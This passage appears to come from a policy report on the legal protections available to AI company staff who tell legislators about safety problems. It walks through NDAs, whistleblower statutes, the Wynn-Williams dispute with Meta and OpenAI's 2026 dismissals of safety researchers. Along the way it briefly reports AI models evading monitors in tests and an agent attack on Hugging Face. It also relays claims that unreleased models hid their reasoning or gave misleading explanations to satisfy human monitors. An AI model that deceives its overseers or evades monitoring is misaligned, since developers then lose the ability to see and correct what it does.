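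The rule protects communication with the SEC, not with Congress, and only about possible securities violations. It would cover a report of a failed monitor only if, for example, the company had told investors that its monitors were reliable.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, people are not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A senator's aide is probably a government official for this purpose, but a public hearing is not "in confidence". The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of contract. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret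 statute.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract on public policy grounds, after weighing the parties' interest in keeping the bargain against the public's interest in breaking it. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order that stopped a drug company from enforcing settlements that barred employees from talking to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination. The judges reasoned that the agency could not do its work if companies could pay potential witnesses not to talk to it. A legislator could make a similar argument, although the agency was investigating conduct that was already unlawful.

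### Dangers that break no law

Section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation of law, Rule 21F-17 requires a securities violation, and most of the public-policy cases involve a crime, fraud or discrimination. A test in which an AI model evades its monitors may be alarming without involving any violation of law.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this gap with the Hugging Face attack. An employee who had foreseen the attack and warned a government body might have had no federal protection, because there was no violation to report. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, narrows the gap, but they note that it protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic," defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A laboratory test that went wrong would be hard to fit under that definition.

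A researcher may be able to link the danger to a commitment the company has broken. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a monitoring failure might show that the company broke its own rules. But the researcher would have to compare the test with the company's statements to the public, investors or regulators, and people who run tests often do not see those statements before publication. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes barring company policies that stop staff from telling the government about significant risks to public welfare or breaches of a company's public commitments. Under that rule, the researcher could report the danger without identifying a broken law.

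### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams directed global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She accepted a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, that accused the company's executives of misconduct. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations and went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop making disparaging remarks about the company, as far as this was within her control.

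About four weeks after the order, on 9 April, she testified to Senator Josh Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee, mainly about Facebook's efforts to enter the Chinese market. Meta said her testimony was false. Hawley said Meta had threatened her with $50,000 in damages each time she mentioned the company in public. She appears to have testified without a subpoena, and no public record indicates that Meta sought damages for the testimony itself.

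Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta continued long after the hearing. In late May 2026 she appeared at the Hay literary festival in Wales and, on legal advice, said nothing. Formosa Deportiva's *La denunciante Sarah Wynn* reports that, according to her complaint, Meta still asked the arbitrator for further sanctions over the appearance. She also alleged that Meta's representatives had followed her public appearances around Britain to document that she said nothing about the company.

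On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in California, claiming that the order violated her First Amendment right to free speech (Berg (2026), in *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). She also argued that she had signed the severance agreement under financial pressure. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies such as Meta, so she would need to show that an arbitrator's order counts as government action, or becomes government action once a court enforces it.

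Meta's lawyers told the judge in August that the whistleblower had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). This is a serious argument, especially as the order was mainly about selling a book. People who settle workplace disputes often want them to stay settled, and companies would pay less if the other side could later resume the dispute in public.

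The judge ruled against Wynn-Williams in September without deciding the free-speech question, finding that she had waived her challenge by participating fully in the arbitration for over a year before suing (Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). An arbitrator had taken only days to issue an emergency order, but eighteen months later no court had decided whether the clause was lawful.

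### Can any contract bar testimony to a legislature?

Lawyers and advocates often say that no contract can stop a person from testifying to Congress. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A legislature needs information to make laws, so its power to gather evidence is part of its power to legislate.
2. Private parties cannot sign away a public power that does not belong to them.
3. A promise not to testify takes evidence away from the legislature.
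4. Courts should not enforce promises that defeat a public power.
5. Therefore, courts should not enforce a promise not to testify.

In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to compel evidence. A witness subpoenaed by a committee therefore has a legal duty to appear and answer, and a private contract cannot cancel that duty. Most non-disclosure agreements include an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Many also require the signer to notify the company first, which gives its lawyers time to object.

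The argument is weaker for voluntary evidence. A company can reply that a promise not to volunteer evidence still leaves the committee able to subpoena it. The best answer is that a committee cannot demand evidence it has never heard of. Members of the minority party depend even more on volunteers because they usually cannot issue subpoenas. This is a good reason for a court to side with the witness, but the court would have to weigh it against the company's interest in confidentiality. A judge might well protect a researcher who told a committee that monitors had failed, but not one who disclosed the design of an unreleased model.

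A California law that took effect in 2019 voids contract terms that waive the right to testify in a legislative proceeding about alleged crimes or sexual harassment. It applies only when a court order, a subpoena or a written request from the legislature calls for the testimony, so an informal telephone call would not qualify. Its drafters evidently did not think the general principle was enough, but they did not extend the law to dangers that are lawful.

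British law is clearer on formal evidence, because parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from being sued for what they tell a select committee. In 2018 Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, relied on this protection when she described her non-disclosure agreement to a House of Commons committee. The Employment Rights Act 1996 also voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's London staff can therefore give evidence to a select committee more safely than the wording of their contracts suggests, though the protection for a private conversation with one member is less certain.

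### The cost of being right

A researcher who would win in court may be unable to afford the case. The company can start a private arbitration, claim damages and ask for an urgent order, and the researcher has to hire a lawyer before anyone considers whether the clause is valid. The legal bill is a small expense for the company, but the researcher may be paying from savings while the company delays a share sale or a new employer hesitates to hire someone in a dispute.

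OpenAI's exit terms may well have been unenforceable. One commenter, in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, argued from general contract principles that a company cannot impose new terms on departing staff without giving them something in return. The commenter had not seen the contracts, and no court ruled on them. Doubts about enforcement would not have helped an employee with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake. A Google DeepMind employee said of the lifetime clause, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

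### Secrets the companies are right to protect

As with government evaluations, some of what AI researchers know should stay secret, including unrepaired security flaws, the designs of unreleased models, and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The threat is real. Police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions at OpenAI weeks before the company dismissed three researchers in October 2026 over suspected leaks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

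These interests justify having a non-disclosure agreement and enforcing it against someone who hands over model weights. They do not justify a non-disparagement agreement, since criticism that reveals no confidential information cannot help a thief or a competitor. They also do not require secrecy about whether a safeguard failed. A company could exempt reports to legislators about safety failures from its non-disclosure agreements and still protect the technical details, much as OpenAI's policy seems intended to do.

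### A call from a senator's aide

In the test case, a senator's aide phones the researcher who ran the test and asks whether a model has ever evaded its monitors. The aide has no subpoena and is not calling on behalf of a committee.

The result is unpublished, so it is almost certainly confidential under the researcher's contract. The researcher is not legally required to answer, so the exception for legally required disclosures does not apply. Rule 21F-17 does not cover a call from the Senate. Trade-secret immunity might cover a private conversation with the aide, but only if the researcher suspects a violation of law, and nobody has suggested that there was one.

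If the company has a policy like OpenAI's, the researcher can cite its promise that staff may report concerns to Congress. A short answer is safest, such as "Yes, in one test, and I'm worried about it." With that answer, the researcher reports a concern about monitoring without explaining how the model did it. The company could still object that an aide to one senator is not an "outside authority", or that answering a question is not the same as reporting a concern. If the company publishes no policy, the researcher has only the public policy argument, which a court would consider after the company had sued.

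Wording also matters under a non-disparagement clause, because "the monitors missed it" is a statement of fact while "the company was reckless" is plainly criticism. A researcher worried about breaching the clause may state only the facts and not say whether the failure was serious, which is what a legislative aide most needs to know.

A researcher whom a legislative aide phones about unpublished tests can also decline to answer. No non-disclosure agreement requires the researcher to lie by saying "no." A careful researcher would say, "I can't discuss unpublished tests on the phone, but I would answer a written request from the committee." The aide would learn that there may be something to ask about and could take the question to the chair. A letter from the committee would strengthen the researcher's case that the public interest outweighs the contract, and a subpoena would create a duty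 to answer.

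## Dismissal and the fear of it

The researcher who took the aide's call risks dismissal as well as a lawsuit over a contract. A dismissal also affects colleagues who never spoke to anyone outside the company, because they notice who has gone and wonder why.

To prove retaliation, people have to show that they made a report or gave evidence, that their employer knew, and that the employer harmed them because of what they said. Emails and dates can usually establish everything except the motive.

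A chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stay silent for fear that they will be, is harder to show because the evidence is what people did not say. An investigator would need to know how often staff spoke up before and after a dismissal, and then rule out other reasons for silence. A researcher may tell a committee nothing because nothing went wrong, because they trust the company to fix the problem, or because nobody asked.

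A company may dismiss a leaker for a good reason and still frighten people who don't know the reason. It may also push out a critic so quietly that nobody else learns of it or is frightened by it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

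All three had taken a side in a debate over how to monitor AI models. Reasoning models write out their working in a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers used these records to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined the company, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this kind of monitoring, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer and write down less.

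Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, according to the Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

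METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Greenblatt was an outsider, but for part of that summer he was working on an investigation that OpenAI had approved.

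On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

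### The two accounts

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information and said its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had admitted in public. In the same statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company's research leaders wrote that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It has not publicly said what the sensitive information was, but *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's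 infrastructure.

The researchers say they shared no confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each also describes being given a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without details and without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
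- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in which they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They also wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that they were not the source of the Astra story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported their fear that colleagues no longer knew where they stood. Korbak has since asked AI companies to write clear rules for how staff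 may deal with auditors.

The dispute depends on what Greenblatt learned on Signal, which outsiders cannot check. If he received details of an unreleased model's design, OpenAI had a serious complaint, since even Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR's staff. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any reporter, but this leaves open whether he received any. Because the researchers used disappearing messages, OpenAI may be unable to show what they wrote, and they may be unable to show that it was harmless.

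The published facts suggest that the leak investigation was genuine. It followed a news story about a closely guarded design, and the security team questioned other employees too. The facts give less support to OpenAI's claim that its policies were "clear". Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and the company's spokeswoman said only that Signal was not approved, not that it was forbidden. Even a genuine investigation could have led OpenAI to dismiss people whom managers already found troublesome. Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

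### The letter of 29 October

Greg Casar reacted to the first reports by saying that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". The House Democrats were slightly more careful in their letter to Sam Altman, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what each researcher had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reported.

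They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. This is probably the most useful question in the letter for legislators, because confirmation that OpenAI had dismissed someone who talked to an oversight body would directly connect its dismissals to evidence for government. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

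The promise the members wanted overlaps with OpenAI's January 2026 policy on reports to outside authorities. But that policy does not clearly cover contact with a safety researcher at a private organisation, which was the kind of contact at issue in October.

### From Signal messages to testimony

The three dismissed researchers had spoken to an outside researcher, not to legislators, so the claim that their dismissal will keep evidence from Congress is an inference. It holds only if OpenAI's remaining staff believe that the three lost their jobs because of outside contact or criticism, and become more guarded as a result. They must also be as guarded with legislators as with safety groups, and legislators must have had something to learn from them.

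Staff have some grounds for the belief, whether or not it is true. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI mentioned their outside contacts when it dismissed them, and the company has given no public explanation that would let employees rule out those contacts as a reason. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Employees who trust the company's leaders may have accepted this.

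The evidence that staff have become more guarded is weaker. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. He is reporting what others told him, and he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. But his claim is plausible, because employees can easily become more cautious, for example by no longer messaging a friend at an evaluation group.

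The argument is weakest in moving from safety groups to legislators. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California law protects employees who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private organisations or the press, and that disclosures to private groups probably should not be protected. A well-informed employee might conclude from the OpenAI case that taking a concern to a Senate committee is safer than sharing it on Signal, while a less informed one may conclude only that the company punishes people who talk. The phone inspections could deter both, since messages to a senator's aide would be on the same phone as messages to Greenblatt.

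It is also unclear how much Congress heard from serving employees before. On 30 September, the day before the dismissals, the Senate subcommittee heard the views of OpenAI's Dan Selsam only because Kokotajlo read them aloud. The October dismissals therefore cannot explain why serving researchers did not speak for themselves at that hearing.

Legislators may lose more information indirectly. Chris Painter had testified to the same subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated with Korbak's help. If staff become wary of METR, its next witness will know less, even if no employee had ever planned to call a senator. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that she was worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The three feared that OpenAI would cut off the evaluators, but it has not. Later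 in October it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner was on its Superalignment team, which worked on how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves, and Izmailov had also spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

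Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had earlier sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

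In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of passing information to outsiders, a researcher replied that the material was harmless, and the public could not see it. A company would produce this pattern if it used leaks as an excuse to remove critics. It would also do so if it enforced secrecy strictly against everyone and safety researchers shared drafts with outsiders more often than other staff, as they probably do. Companies also dismiss leakers when safety is not in dispute, as Meta did with about 20 employees in early 2025.

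OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026 after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Before she left, she told colleagues that she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT. She also thought that its safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

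OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, and praised her contributions. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) notes that an advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider the feature. Landymore hints that the accusation was a cover, but the evidence is mainly the order of events. Her case matters to legislators because a vice president for policy is the kind of person a company sends to a hearing. Her successors know that she criticised a product internally and lost her job, but they cannot tell whether one caused the other.

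### Why another ground is hard to disprove

In many American employment cases, the worker must first show facts that suggest retaliation. The employer then states a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the worker must show that this was not the real reason. Some whistleblower laws require less proof, but the worker still needs evidence about decisions that managers made in private.

Employees who claim retaliation usually start with timing. In 2001 the Supreme Court indicated that timing alone can suggest a link between a complaint and a punishment only if the two are very close together, and that a gap of 20 months suggested no link. Timing is weak evidence in safety researchers' cases because raising concerns is their job. Korbak had been raising them for months, so almost any dismissal date would have closely followed a complaint. Because such complaints are routine, OpenAI can also point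 to many other researchers who complain regularly and keep their jobs.

A comparison with other employees would help more. If OpenAI tolerated disappearing messages among staff who never criticised it, the ground for dismissing Korbak and Balesni would look like an excuse. Rules that almost everyone breaks are the most useful to an employer looking for a pretext, and Korbak says using disappearing messages is a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. But only the company knows how many of its staff use them, which of those staff its investigators questioned in September, and what happened to the ones it kept.

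Managers may honestly believe that a researcher mishandled information and also be glad to see a critic go. When both motives are present, courts have to ask whether the employer would have dismissed the person without the criticism. OpenAI says that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The best test of that claim would be its records of how it treated earlier mistakes by less critical employees.

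Even if the dismissed researchers could prove everything they allege, the law might still not protect them. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for talking to METR. If so, the dismissal may have been lawful, because METR is a private organisation. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning his managers. The law might protect him in that case, but the evidence for this motive is weaker.

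Companies have honest reasons for saying little about dismissals. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and a detailed accusation could damage the researchers or reveal the secret it wants to protect. It could still have given each of the three a written explanation, which they say they never received. That would have protected their privacy and let them answer the charge, although it would also have given their lawyers something to challenge.

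### Other pressures to stay silent

Money is the best-documented of the other pressures. A dismissed employee normally loses any equity that has not yet vested. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement shows how much money people can risk by speaking freely, but not how many have decided they could not afford to. At Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, a researcher who gives alarming testimony might also lower the value of colleagues' savings.

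Foreign staff on an H-1B visa, the main US work visa for specialists, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Any effect of this deadline on AI researchers' willingness to testify is a guess.

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher whom one company has dismissed for a breach of trust may struggle to persuade another to share its secrets. But safety specialists are in demand, and the evidence is mixed. METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI named him as a suspected leaker. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, before he resigned and criticised the industry. Dismissed researchers may well find work, though perhaps at a non-profit that cannot match their old pay.

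Loyalty to colleagues is harder to separate from money. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023, and that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo appeared not to have signed. Many signers stood to lose financially if the company collapsed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that during the investigation that led to his dismissal, the company asked whether he and his team were loyal to it. Loyalty can also keep people quiet without pressure from managers. Even in the letter disputing their dismissals, the three researchers wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have worked at OpenAI.

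Political attacks are easier to document than their effects. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, The Daily Wire published a commentary dismissing him as an entry-level employee who had become a whistleblower within months, though it acknowledged that he had spent about three years at OpenAI first. Coxon testified in New York four weeks after he resigned. In October President Trump posted that the White House would consider anyone who did not use his preferred term for AI "THE ENEMY!", AP reported. The threat was about vocabulary, but Trump had also called fears about AI a hoax. Government evaluators ultimately work for him, so they have more reason to worry about the threat than company researchers do.

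### Signs that staff still speak

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had only 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* named five of the 11, all of whom had already left the company. The four who still worked there signed anonymously.

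The July letter is good evidence against a general fear of expressing opinions about AI. It is weaker evidence about testimony, because its signers took a position on policy without having to reveal what had happened in any test. A thousand signatures also give each signer some protection, since no company can dismiss that many of its researchers. The letter came more than two months before the OpenAI dismissals. Wang signed it, but nothing OpenAI has said connects her signature to her dismissal.

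Serving staff also spoke out under their own names in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public, "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger's standing may give him more freedom than a junior researcher has, and Anthropic's leaders had spoken openly about such risks. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Legislators would encounter this as softened wording rather than silence.

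Other insiders waited to speak out until they left. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who announced their departures in February, some with public warnings. People who speak out only when they leave may have feared for their jobs, or may have stopped believing they could change the company from inside.

The most important evidence from after the dismissals is an Axios report of 24 November, which cited more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers, or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also described tests in which the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* added that multiple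 employees thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The committee in the test case wants very similar information.

If fear had silenced the companies' staff, it would be surprising for two dozen sources to speak to Axios. They also took a larger legal risk than they would have by speaking to Congress, if Bullock is right that the law does not protect disclosures to the press. But neither IBTimes UK nor Tom's Hardware names any of the employees, and the researcher both quote is anonymous. Neither reports how many sources let Axios publish their names, so their articles don't show that all of them refused.

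Anonymity is a much bigger problem for a committee than for a newspaper. A reporter can compare many accounts and publish what they have in common, but a hearing needs a witness who will take an oath and answer follow-up questions. After the Axios report, Casar said that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". The evidence fits a selective chilling effect better than a general one. Staff share opinions openly and give facts to reporters they trust to protect them, but few current employees have put their names to facts about particular tests.

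A survey could measure fear of dismissal better than open letters and press interviews, which record only people who spoke. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed government employees, and about 42,000 replied. Of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had experienced reprisal or threats of it. Yet employees said they cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than whether it would punish them. If AI company staff feel the same way, they may be as discouraged when Congress hears warnings and passes no law as when someone is dismissed.

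These figures come from government workers with stronger job protections, so they are weak evidence of the size of the problem at AI companies. A useful survey of AI researchers would ask whether they would answer a factual question from a committee about a failed test, and what would stop them. Someone independent would need to run it, with enough respondents at each company to keep individuals from being identified, and repeat it after events such as the October dismissals.

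### The researcher in the test case, two months later

Suppose the researcher in the test case answers the senator's aide, "Yes, in one test, and I'm worried about it." Two months later the company investigates an unrelated leak to the press. Its security team asks to see the researcher's phone and finds disappearing messages to a friend at an evaluation group. The company dismisses the researcher for mishandling sensitive information.

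The researcher can prove the call to the aide took place, but can prove the company knew of it only if the aide's number was on the phone when security looked. If the managers did not know about the call, they could not have been retaliating for it. Even if they knew, they can point to the messages, which broke a real rule. To counter that, the researcher would need to find colleagues who had sent similar messages and kept their jobs, and those colleagues have good reason not to come forward.

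The colleague at the next desk helped run the test and knows only that someone who talked to the Senate is gone. When committee staff call, the colleague says, "I'm afraid I can't help you." If they ask whether anyone told the colleague not to talk, the colleague can truthfully say no.

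## Laws that protect company staff who speak to legislators

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has protected workers one industry at a time, usually after a scandal, and states have added their own rules. Two researchers who tell a senator the same thing can therefore have different rights because they work in different states, or because only one of them works for a publicly traded company. This makes it hard for researchers to know what their rights are, so one who declines to talk to committee staff may be turning down a conversation that the law would protect.

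Whether a report counts as a protected disclosure depends on five tests:

- who the law covers, such as employees, former employees or contractors
- which subjects it covers, and in particular whether a danger is enough or the report must concern a breach of law
- how firmly the person must believe what they report
- which recipients count, and whether a legislator is one of them
- what the person can win if the employer retaliates

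Debates about AI whistleblower laws mostly concern what staff can report, but for disclosures to legislators, the recipient matters just as much. A law may protect an engineer who writes to a regulator but not one who answers a senator's question. Some laws cover evidence given at a hearing but perhaps not a phone call, or disclosures to a member of Congress but not to a city council.

The table applies the tests to the main laws and to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Congress has not passed.

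| Law | Who | Subject | Belief | Do legislators count? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on investors and related offences; breaches of SEC rules | Reasonable | Yes, any member or committee of Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | Reasonable | Only for someone who has also gone to the SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
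| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Reasonable | Yes for testimony to a public inquiry; unclear for informal contact | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53 | Reasonable | Congress probably; the state legislature is not listed | Court orders, legal fees |
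| New York Labor Law 740 (also covers breaches of the RAISE Act) | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable | Yes, at every level, including legislative staff | Reinstatement, back pay, punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act (also covers breaches of SB 315) | Employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger | Good faith | Yes for testimony to state and local bodies; unclear for Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
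| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Reasonable grounds | Only under the strict conditions for going public | Interim relief, compensation |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff | Offences, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Reasonable | Yes, MPs, on matters that a listed regulator handles | Uncapped compensation |
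| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, dangers that a company mishandles | Reasonable | Yes, any member or committee of Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |

### Federal laws written for investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its whistleblower section protects an employee who gives information to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", and the employee need not go to a regulator first. However, the protection depends on what the employee discloses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that staff of listed companies with AI products may be protected if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach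 of SEC rules. As with the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements, a researcher who reports a failed monitor would have to connect the failure to investors.

Early cases under the Act also raised the question of who it covered. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recounts a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed because the Labor Department read the law too narrowly. Many of the workers had been employed by private subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the protection to the staff of listed companies' contractors. The Act still does not protect most staff of AI companies that remain private.

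The rules of proof favour the worker. An employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The OpenAI researchers would therefore have less to prove about their managers' motives, but only in cases about fraud or SEC rules.

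The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous, with double back pay and the right to go straight to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It therefore does not protect a researcher who tells only a senator. A researcher who also sends the information to the SEC before the company retaliates may qualify under both acts.

Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Gitau and colleagues point out that retaliating against someone for giving law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence is punishable by up to ten years in prison, but that this law does not cover retaliation for a report to Congress.

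### California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, or who testify before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". Testimony at a committee hearing should qualify. A call from a senator's aide is less clearly covered, because an aide is not ordinarily a government agency and nobody has opened an inquiry. The section also does not stop employers from acting against employees who break the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an AI company could argue that the employee did so.

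A danger that breaks no law falls outside section 1102.5. SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI, fills part of the gap. It protects staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The last phrase narrows the protection considerably, because it brings in the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which a single incident would have to reach. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must also do one of these things:

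- give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers foreseeable risks, so the protection can apply before anyone dies. But the employee has to connect what they saw to harm on that scale, and the connection is rarely obvious from a single test result.

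The threshold does not apply to a report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its published safety framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This may be the more useful half of the protection for researchers.

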